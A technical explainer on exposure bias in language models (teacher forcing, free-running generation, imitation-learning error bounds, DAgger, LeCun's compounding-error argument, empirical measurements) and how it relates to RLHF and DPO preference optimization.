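# What exposure bias research teaches about preference optimization of language models

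## What are exposure bias and preference optimization?

Exposure bias is the mismatch that arises when a language model trains only on text from a dataset and then has to continue text it produced itself. Preference optimization is a family of methods that train a language model to favor responses that people, or models standing in for people, judge to be better. Researchers working on machine translation, image captioning and summarization named exposure bias in 2015 and debated for several years how much harm it does. Preference optimization is a newer subject and is now a routine step in training large language models. In both subjects, it matters who wrote the text from which the model makes its predictions during training.

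### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens already written (the prefix), it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

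Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it, and $\pi$ is the model. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi$ a policy because it is a rule for choosing the next token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and standard training increases that sum over the responses in a dataset.

Suppose a half-trained model is learning to translate the French sentence "Elle a versé le thé dans une tasse", and the dataset gives the translation "She poured the tea into a cup", with each word counted as one token. Given the correct words before each one, the model assigns the seven words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is about 0.17, and its negative logarithm, which is the training loss, is about 1.78. Just over half of that loss comes from the fourth word, where the model gave "tea" a probability of only 0.4 and "cup" 0.5.

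In training, this error adds 0.92 (the negative logarithm of 0.4) to the loss. The update makes "tea" more likely, and the next prediction starts from "She poured the tea" whichever word the model favored, a method called teacher forcing. The name comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), which is about recurrent networks in general, not text. The paper defines teacher forcing as replacing a unit's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", in all later computation. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces this definition. Teacher forcing is useful because if the wrong word stayed in the prefix, the remaining target words would no longer fit what came before them, and the model would be penalized at every later position for a single mistake.

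When someone uses the finished model, it has no reference translation, so it picks or samples a token from its own distribution and adds that token to the input for the next step. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) call this the free-running mode in *Professor Forcing*. The example below shows both modes with the same model, always taking the most likely word.

| Step | Prefix under teacher forcing | Prefix in free-running generation | Word the free-running model adds |
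|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (French sentence only) | (French sentence only) | She |
| 2 | She | She | poured |
| 3 | She poured | She poured | the |
| 4 | She poured the | She poured the | cup |
| 5 | She poured the tea | She poured the cup | into |
| 6 | She poured the tea into | She poured the cup into | a |
| 7 | She poured the tea into a | She poured the cup into a | cup |

At step 5, continuing the right-hand sentence with "of tea" would still have preserved most of the meaning. By step 7, no single word can make it a good translation. The reference translation never contains the prefix "She poured the cup", so this training example could not have taught the model to continue it with "of tea".

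### The definition

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They defined it as the discrepancy that occurs when a model is trained only on text drawn from the data and never on "its own predictions". They expected errors to accumulate quickly as a result.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the same discrepancy in the same year and proposed mixing the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. They argued that one wrong choice can put the model in a state very different from those it encountered in training, where it has no good basis for choosing and so makes more bad choices.

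Exposure bias comes from how a model is trained. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) contrasts it with label bias, which comes from the model's form. Label bias arises because next-token probabilities must add up to one after every prefix, so the continuations of a wrong prefix share as much probability as those of a right one. Changing the training prefixes does not remove this constraint.

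The definition only describes a difference between two sets of prefixes, so one can accept it while doubting that the difference does much harm. Writers still conflate the difference with the harm. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats exposure bias as a case of covariate shift, the general statistical term for inputs that are distributed differently in training and in use, which seems right. It also claims that behavior on the unfamiliar prefixes inevitably degenerates into hallucination. This much stronger claim does not follow from the definition, because a model might generalize perfectly well to prefixes it never saw. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reported an active debate about how much the difference matters.

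### Three things people confuse with it

Ordinary prediction error is the easiest of these to mistake for exposure bias, because exposure bias occurs only after the model has made such an error. The 0.4 on "tea" is an ordinary prediction error, made after a prefix with no errors. If the model matched the true next-token distribution after every prefix in the data, text sampled from it would be distributed exactly like the data, and there would be no mismatch. Exposure bias can add extra error at later steps, caused by the prefixes that earlier errors produced.

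One can separate the two by measuring the same error on two kinds of prefix. Let $o$ be the ideal next-token distribution, and let KL stand for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The error accumulated over the first $l$ tokens, with prefixes drawn from a source $d$, is

$$E_d(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim d}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

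This is ordinary prediction error when $d$ is the dataset, but it also includes any error from exposure bias when $d$ is the model's own output. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) takes the difference between the two, using a larger teacher model in place of $o$. Arora and colleagues express the difference as a percentage of the error on data prefixes. They also point out that perplexity, the standard score for language models, cannot measure this difference because it is computed only on data prefixes.

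A stand-in for $o$ is unavoidable because a dataset records what came next after "She poured the tea" but has no correct answer for "She poured the cup". Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as the stand-in. That model also learned from human-written prefixes, so its estimates for garbled ones deserve some caution.

Search error is a fault of decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into one output. In the example, greedy decoding chose "cup" (0.5) over "tea" (0.4). If the model gives the words "into", "a" and "cup" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 after the wrong prefix, the last four words of the bad sentence have a joint probability of 0.045, against 0.26 for those of the good one. So the model ranks the correct sentence higher, but greedy decoding missed it by picking the most probable word at each step. Beam search, which keeps the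 $k$ best partial sentences at each step, would have found it with $k = 2$, though Ranzato and colleagues note that the running time grows in proportion to $k$.

Diagnosing a search error means taking the model's probabilities as given. Exposure bias raises the concern that those probabilities are poor after unfamiliar prefixes, and even a perfect search would have to rely on them. In practice the two problems interact. Bengio and colleagues thought beam search could reduce the mismatch between training and generation, because an early mistake is no longer final, but they also observed that with recurrent networks it is only practical to keep a small number of candidates.

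Standard training also has a gap between its per-token loss and the measure people care about. Translation researchers usually judged output by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. A model can improve its average next-word loss without improving its BLEU score. Ranzato and colleagues listed this as a second drawback, separate from exposure bias. Their comparison of methods supports the distinction, since feeding a model its own predictions while still scoring one word at a time avoids exposure bias but doesn't address the second problem. Their algorithm, MIXER, was meant to address both. Conversely, training can compare whole responses, none of which the model being trained wrote, as one of the most widely used preference methods does.

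### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

BLEU requires a reference text. An open-ended request may have no reference and no formula for quality, so developers ask people to judge the outputs. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected human judgments of how well a version of GPT-2 continued stories in a given style and summarized text. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. The researchers had first asked for absolute scores but found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers.

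The usual form today is the preference pair: one prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. To get from choices to scores, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^1) - r(x, y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

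Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding a constant to every score for the same prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model allows for disagreement between judges, which can be substantial. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarization tasks, where guessing would give 25%. The model rules out circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

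### The RLHF objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x, y)$, so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

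The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. That copy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is teacher-forced training on example responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

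Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is commonly applied once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied at every token. The penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's.

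The important symbol for exposure bias is the subscript $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$, which means that the policy trains on responses it generated, so every prefix in them is its own. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions in one language from evidence in another, cites exposure bias as a reason to skip supervised fine-tuning on the task data and go straight to reinforcement learning.

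### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the derivation, which begins from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

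In words, the best policy is the reference model with high-scoring responses made more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

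and the last term is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the recorded choices probable gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

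The first logarithm inside the parentheses measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Applying $-\log \sigma$ turns it into a classification loss that shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

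At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowering that of the rejected one by 5 reduces the loss to 0.31. Lowering the two log-probabilities by 5 and 15 respectively gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

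Each $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ in this formula is the sum of token log-probabilities defined at the beginning of the section, with prefixes taken from the stored response. DPO on a fixed dataset therefore runs the policy in teacher-forcing mode twice per pair, once on the chosen text and once on the rejected text, and never in free-running mode. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls this kind of training, with a static dataset and no sampling, off-policy. Sometimes the stored responses come from the reference model, so they resemble what the policy would write at the start of training, but less and less as the policy changes.

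The DPO loss, however, accepts pairs generated by the policy as well as pairs from an existing dataset, as *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) notes. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe the online version as a loop. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, and an annotator (often another AI model) marks the better one. Training on that batch with the DPO loss produces a new policy, which generates the responses for the next batch.

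Even here, the text is slightly out of date by the end of each round, because the policy changes while it trains on the batch. RLHF has the same lag, but milder. For example, Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of sampled responses before drawing a new batch.

| Method | Who wrote the text in training | Do the policy's own prefixes appear? | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, or another model | No | The correct next token at every position |
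| Offline DPO | People, other models, or the reference model before training began | At most those of the starting model | Which of two stored responses is better |
| Online DPO | The policy, as of the latest round | Yes | Which of two fresh responses is better |
| RLHF | The policy, as of the latest batch | Yes | One score per response from the reward model, plus a penalty at each token for leaving the reference model |

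## Do a model's own mistakes compound in theory?

Robotics researchers studied the same mismatch before it had a name in language generation. When a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, most of its training data comes from the middle of the road, so it has few examples of how to get back once it drifts toward the edge. The resulting theory gives an upper bound on how fast mistakes can compound. It also applies to text, with prefixes in place of road positions and tokens in place of steering commands.

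### Teacher forcing as behavior cloning

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as an expert does. The policy takes an action in each state, and that action leads to a new state. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, treating the pairs of states and actions as independent examples.

Arora and colleagues spelled out the correspondence with language. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and appending the token gives the next state. The expert is whoever wrote the data, represented by a next-token distribution $o$. With the negative log-probability as the loss, behavior cloning minimizes

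$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim o}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim o(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})}\big[-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

This is the teacher-forcing loss. Subtracting the expert's loss does not change which model is best, but it turns each term into a KL divergence, so a perfect imitator has zero loss.

A language model's prefix contains every token the model has written, including the wrong ones, whereas in driving, a single camera image does not show how the car reached the edge of the road.

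### Linear and quadratic growth

Suppose for now that any action other than the expert's is a mistake. Let $e_t$ be the policy's probability of a mistake at step $t$ when the expert supplied the prefix, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all $T$ steps. If mistakes have no effect on later steps, the policy makes $e_1 + \dots + e_T = Te$ mistakes on average.

For the worst case, consider the first mistake. Until then the policy's prefix is identical to the expert's, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that the policy might be wrong at every remaining step, which makes $T - t + 1$ mistakes including the first. Therefore

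$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result for any task whose cost per step is between 0 and 1, where the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2 e$.

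If $e_t = 0.001$ at every step and $T = 100$, a model whose mistakes don't affect later steps makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If every step after the first mistake is wrong, the middle expression gives an upper bound of $0.001 \times 5050 = 5.05$, about fifty times as many. Doubling the length doubles the average to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the upper bound to 20.1.

The looser limit of $T^2 e = 10$ allows for mistakes concentrated at the start. A policy that gets the first token wrong with probability 0.1, but makes no later mistakes on expert prefixes, has the same average $e$. If a wrong first token causes mistakes on all 99 remaining tokens, the policy makes 10 mistakes on average.

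Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

That comes to about 4.7 for the numbers above. A string of binary outputs fits this formula if each slip flips all later outputs until another slip flips them back.

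Arora and colleagues write that a language model's total error lies between $Te$ and $T^2 e$, but the lower figure holds only if errors neither accumulate nor shrink. A policy that never erred again after its first mistake would make slightly fewer than $Te$ mistakes.

For text, the quadratic upper bound is also better read as a guide to how errors might grow than as a strict limit. Its derivation assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, but Arora and colleagues use KL divergence, which has no maximum. A prefix also usually has more than one right continuation, since two good translators will often choose different words. Arora and colleagues did, however, measure near-quadratic growth in a GPT-2 model.

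### DAgger

The quadratic bound uses the policy's error rate on the expert's prefixes. Ross and colleagues proved a different bound for a policy with error rate $e$ on its own prefixes. Its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

This follows from replacing the expert with the policy one step at a time, from the first of the $T$ steps to the last. Each replacement changes the cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert in the state it has reached. Disagreements occur with average probability $e$ and each adds at most $u$ to the cost, so the $T$ replacements together add at most $uTe$.

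The size of $u$ depends on whether an expert could repair the mistake. After "She poured the cup", an expert could still write "of tea", so $u$ would be small. If an expert could not repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

To get a low error rate on its own prefixes, a policy has to train on them. Ross and Bagnell's earlier proposals included training a separate policy for each step in order, which is impractical for long sequences. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy as follows:

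1. Collect examples of the expert acting, and train a first policy to imitate them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these labeled states to all the earlier data and retrain on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the translation example, the expert would label "She poured the cup" with "of". But the policy's own next word, "into", stays in the text, so the expert must also label "She poured the cup into", and so on to the end. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions to keep a poor first policy from filling the dataset with states that later policies never reach. Ross and colleagues found that letting the policy act alone from the second round often worked best.

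The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new dataset each round. Retraining on all the data so far keeps the average loss across rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each round's data comes from that round's policy, so if the average loss is low, at least one policy does well on the states it visits itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, some policy has an error of at most $e_N + O(1/T)$ on its own states, where $e_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the data from all $N$ rounds. Substituting this error for $e$ in the $uTe$ bound restores linear growth in $T$, provided $u$ stays small.

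This proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training does not have. $e_N$ can also be well above the original $e$, because one policy now has to predict well after both clean and garbled prefixes.

The method also needs an expert who is available throughout training and knows what to do in situations that a good performer would have avoided. For *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planning program, which could label these situations automatically. A human writer would have to supply a next word for every flawed prefix. With a limited number of sampled trajectories per round, the guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$. Each trajectory has $T$ states to label, so the total labeling grows with $T^3$. Ross and colleagues thought a finer analysis might reduce the number of rounds to about $T$. A stronger language model is a cheaper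 expert than a human writer, and on-policy distillation is based on this idea.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that errors make language models unfixable. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined $e$ as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

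$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially. He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The table compares this formula with the two cases above, using $e = 0.001$ throughout.

| Length in tokens | Chance of no mistake, $(1-e)^n$ | Expected mistakes if they stay separate | Expected mistakes if every token after the first mistake is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
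| 100 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 10 | 9,001 |

In LeCun's formula, the error rate stays at $e$ however long the text gets, so mistakes don't compound. The chance of a correct answer falls with length because a single fatal token spoils the answer, and a longer answer has more opportunities for one. A human writer who made irreparable errors at the same rate would have the same chance of a correct answer. So the formula is not really about exposure bias, and training on the model's own prefixes would help only by reducing $e$.

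The formula also assumes that errors are independent. LeCun (2025) added that assumption to a later version of the slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun had already called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Without it, the chain rule still gives the exact probability that no fatal token occurs, $\prod_t (1 - e_t)$, where $e_t$ is now the chance of a fatal token at step $t$ given that none has occurred so far. This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, but errors in text may well be concentrated in a few places.

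Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of an error that makes the answer wrong, and the other tokens carry no risk. The answer is correct with probability 0.90. If the same ten decisions are explained in 2,000 tokens, the probability is still 0.90, but the formula gives 0.82 when applied with the original average error rate. Errors can also cluster by prompt. If half of all prompts carry no risk and the other half have $e = 0.002$, the average rate is 0.001. The formula then predicts that 37% of 1,000-token answers are correct, but 57% are.

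The other assumption is that no later token can undo an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet this condition, particularly those guided by a verifier that checks the model's output. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

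Even slow recovery makes a large difference. If a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and gets back on track with probability 0.01, the chance that it is on track levels off at $0.01/0.011$, or about 0.91. Checking answers also helps, even if the token error rate stays the same. If 37% of 1,000-token answers are correct, five independent attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability 0.90, and a program that can recognize correct answers can pick it out.

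In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems that generate many candidates and select the best, which LeCun describes as "no longer pure LLMs". Excluding these systems narrows his claim without answering the point about correction, since a model can revise its work within a single response. His formula fits tasks where the chance of a fatal error is steady and errors cannot be undone, but it does not show that generating text one token at a time is doomed in general.

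### When the model could match the expert exactly

The bounds so far take the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra asked in 2024, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, what error rate training actually produces. Their result is easiest to state in the form that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give for language models. It measures the gap between the trained model and the expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole responses:

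$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \Big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same response. Let $\Pi$ be the model class, meaning all the models that training could return, with $|\Pi|$ members. If the expert is one of them and training uses $n$ expert sequences, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, o) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

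where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. The length $T$ does not appear. Moreover, for any way of scoring whole responses between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most $D_H$. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.018, whether the responses have 100 tokens or 10,000.

The log loss matters here because, summed over the tokens of a response, it equals the negative log-probability of the whole response. Next-token training is therefore also maximum-likelihood estimation of whole sequences. Guarantees for other common losses, such as squared error, scale worse with length. Since the trained model's distribution over whole responses is close to the expert's, the model rarely reaches a prefix that the expert would not have written. The guarantee therefore holds even though the model may continue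 such a prefix very badly.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound. For a fixed number of training sequences, longer sequences provide more tokens to learn from, so the error rate per token, $e$, falls roughly as $1/T$, at least for an expert with one right action per step. Putting that rate into $T^2 e$ gives a total that grows in proportion to $T$, a constant fraction of the response.

The theorem assumes that the training sequences are independent samples from the expert, that the optimizer finds the best-fitting model, and that the total score stays between 0 and 1 however long the response is. It also assumes that the model class doesn't grow quickly with length, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same parameters at every position but not for one with separate parameters for each. The theorem is stated for a finite class, but standard techniques extend it to infinite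 ones. The least plausible assumption is that the class contains the expert, because a model of limited size has to approximate the distribution of all the text on the internet, and a small model often trains on the outputs of a much larger one.

### When it could not

If the expert is outside the class, the best one can ask for is a model nearly as good as the closest member. Rohatgi and colleagues look for guarantees of the form

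$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, o) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, o) \;+\; (\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows})$$

and ask how small the factor $C$ can be. For ordinary next-token training with the log loss, they show that $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$.

A class of two models shows how this can happen. Suppose each prompt has one right response, which the expert always gives. Model A gives it too, except on one prompt in a thousand, where it assigns each correct token a probability of only 0.5. Model B assigns the correct first token a probability of 0.55 on every prompt and is perfect afterwards. A is better, since B gets the first token wrong 45% of the time. B's average loss is $-\log 0.55$, about 0.60, at any response length. For responses of $T$ tokens, A's average loss is $0.001 \times T \times \log 2$, which is 0.07 for 100 tokens and 0.69 for 1,000. Beyond about 860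 tokens, B has the lower loss, so training selects it, however much data is available.

In this example no mistake leads to another. The harm comes from the log loss, which penalizes a rare failure more heavily the longer the response is. Rohatgi and colleagues use "error amplification" to mean growth of error with length, so the term includes more than the compounding mistakes that Ranzato and colleagues had in mind when they named exposure bias.

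If the class contains models that assign almost no probability to something the expert writes, there may be no finite $C$. One of the paper's theorems rules this out by assuming that the expert never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that any model in the class gives it. The factor is then at most of order $T \log W / \delta$. Choosing among models trained on separate portions of the data removes the dependence on $\delta$.

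Improving much further is hard for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such methods must sometimes have a factor proportional to $T$, even with unlimited data. Their theorem assumes separate parameters for each position, and their proof uses an example where the squared distance from the expert to the best model is $2^{-T}$. For 100 tokens, a hundred times that squared distance is still negligible. The theorem therefore limits what these methods can guarantee, but gives little reason to expect damage in practice. The result for the log loss is more worrying, because it also holds when the best model's distance from the expert is appreciable.

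The data do contain enough information to avoid dependence on length. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, achieves a constant $C$ by comparing the probabilities that pairs of models assign to whole sequences. It limits how much any one sequence can count, so A's rare failures would no longer outweigh its successes. But it requires finding the model that does best in its worst comparison with a rival, which is impractical for large classes of models.

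Rohatgi and colleagues also give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot prevent $C$ from growing with length. They study autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. If learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, then no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length and the number of features can reduce $C$ to a constant, or even to $\exp((\log T)^{1-c})$ for a fixed $c > 0$. The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$. For two-token vocabularies, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about $T/K$, but its running time rises steeply as $K$ increases.

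The hardness result does not apply if the learner can see the probabilities the expert assigns to tokens, as a small model can when it learns from a larger one.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning fits this theory directly, since its example responses are the expert's demonstrations. Preference optimization has something like an expert in $\pi^*$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which is the distribution over responses that the policy would ideally match. But nobody has samples from $\pi^*$. The responses in a preference dataset come from some other source, and a chosen response may be poor, because it only had to be preferred to the rejected one.

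Without demonstrations, there is no correct next token, so there is no error rate $e$ to put into the bounds. The theorem of Foster and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it relies on how well the model fits whole sequences from the expert, and the DPO loss measures only how well it fits comparisons. We can't infer good free-running responses from a low loss on stored pairs without a further assumption about which responses the pairs cover.

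The policy's performance still depends on the prefixes it produces itself, so the reason for running it during training does carry over. Online DPO and RLHF do run it, much as DAgger does in its second step, but their feedback is much less specific than DAgger's. If two translations both begin "She poured the cup", labeling the better one does not show that "cup" was the mistake, or that "of tea" would have repaired it.

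## How large is the effect when it is measured?

Between 2018 and 2022, estimates of the harm from exposure bias ranged from about 1% to about 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in text length, decoding method and what researchers measured. Researchers have since deliberately put mistakes into large models' contexts and often found larger effects.

### Late words in a translation

Translation researchers had noticed that the right half of a machine-translated sentence is usually less accurate than the left half. The standard explanation was error propagation, in which an early mistake causes later ones. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training some models to write each sentence from last word to first.

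In English-to-Chinese translation, the models that wrote from right to left scored 7.01 BLEU on the left half and 5.77 on the right. They should have done worse on the left half, which they wrote last, if error propagation were the main cause. Models that wrote in the usual order also did better on the left half, scoring 7.41 against 5.91. In Japanese, the right half scored higher in both orders. Wu and colleagues attributed the pattern to grammar. English tends to put the main subject first and its modifiers later, while Japanese mostly does the opposite.

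Wu and colleagues also fed the models the reference translation as the prefix at every step, so that the prefix contained none of the models' own mistakes. For English to Chinese in the usual order, this raised BLEU by 1.70 in the half written first and by 2.64 in the half written second. The half written second gained more in every language pair and in both writing orders, so error propagation exists, but Wu and colleagues concluded that earlier papers had overstated it. Even these gains may overestimate the harm, because a reference prefix also reveals which of many acceptable wordings the human translator chose, and BLEU rewards matching that wording.

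### Replacing the model's prefix with real text

Errors seemed more likely to build up in open-ended writing, where no source sentence constrains the text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, using a 16-layer Transformer trained on half of a large Wikipedia dataset. They had the model continue prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself, then divided the score of the first set of continuations by the score of the second. The ratio is above 1 if the model's own prefixes make its continuations worse.

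For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 and did not grow with length. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results. Shuffling the words of the real prefixes, to check that the method could detect damage, raised the ratio to 1.06 at 20 tokens and 1.10 at 60. The model's own text was therefore far less harmful than shuffled text.

BLEU here compared each continuation with Wikipedia text in general, so a fluent continuation that ignored its prefix could still score well. He et al. therefore also compared next-token distributions. They treated a large model as the true distribution and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. The small model had plenty of errors to propagate, since its perplexity on real text was 84, compared with 24 for the large model. Yet the average distance between the two models' next-token distributions was at most 3%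 greater on prefixes generated by the small model than on those generated by the large model. On shuffled prefixes, it was nearly 90% greater.

Human raters found little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, continuations of real prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for fit with the context, and again the gaps did not clearly grow. The gap in fit probably overstates the harm, because raters have more trouble seeing how a continuation fits when the prefix itself is confused.

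The model could even repair some of the damage from a shuffled prefix, since the loss shrank when it wrote more text before the scoring began. He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts the accumulation of errors. They also noted that a ratio near 1 on their measures does not mean that the text is good, because a model that ignores the prefix and picks words by overall frequency would show no exposure bias.

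### Error growth in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They gave the smallest GPT-2 model 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each and let it write until the text reached 512 tokens or ended. They measured its error against their stand-in for the ideal distribution, added it up, and compared the total with the error the same model would have made on real prefixes.

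| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together hold 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
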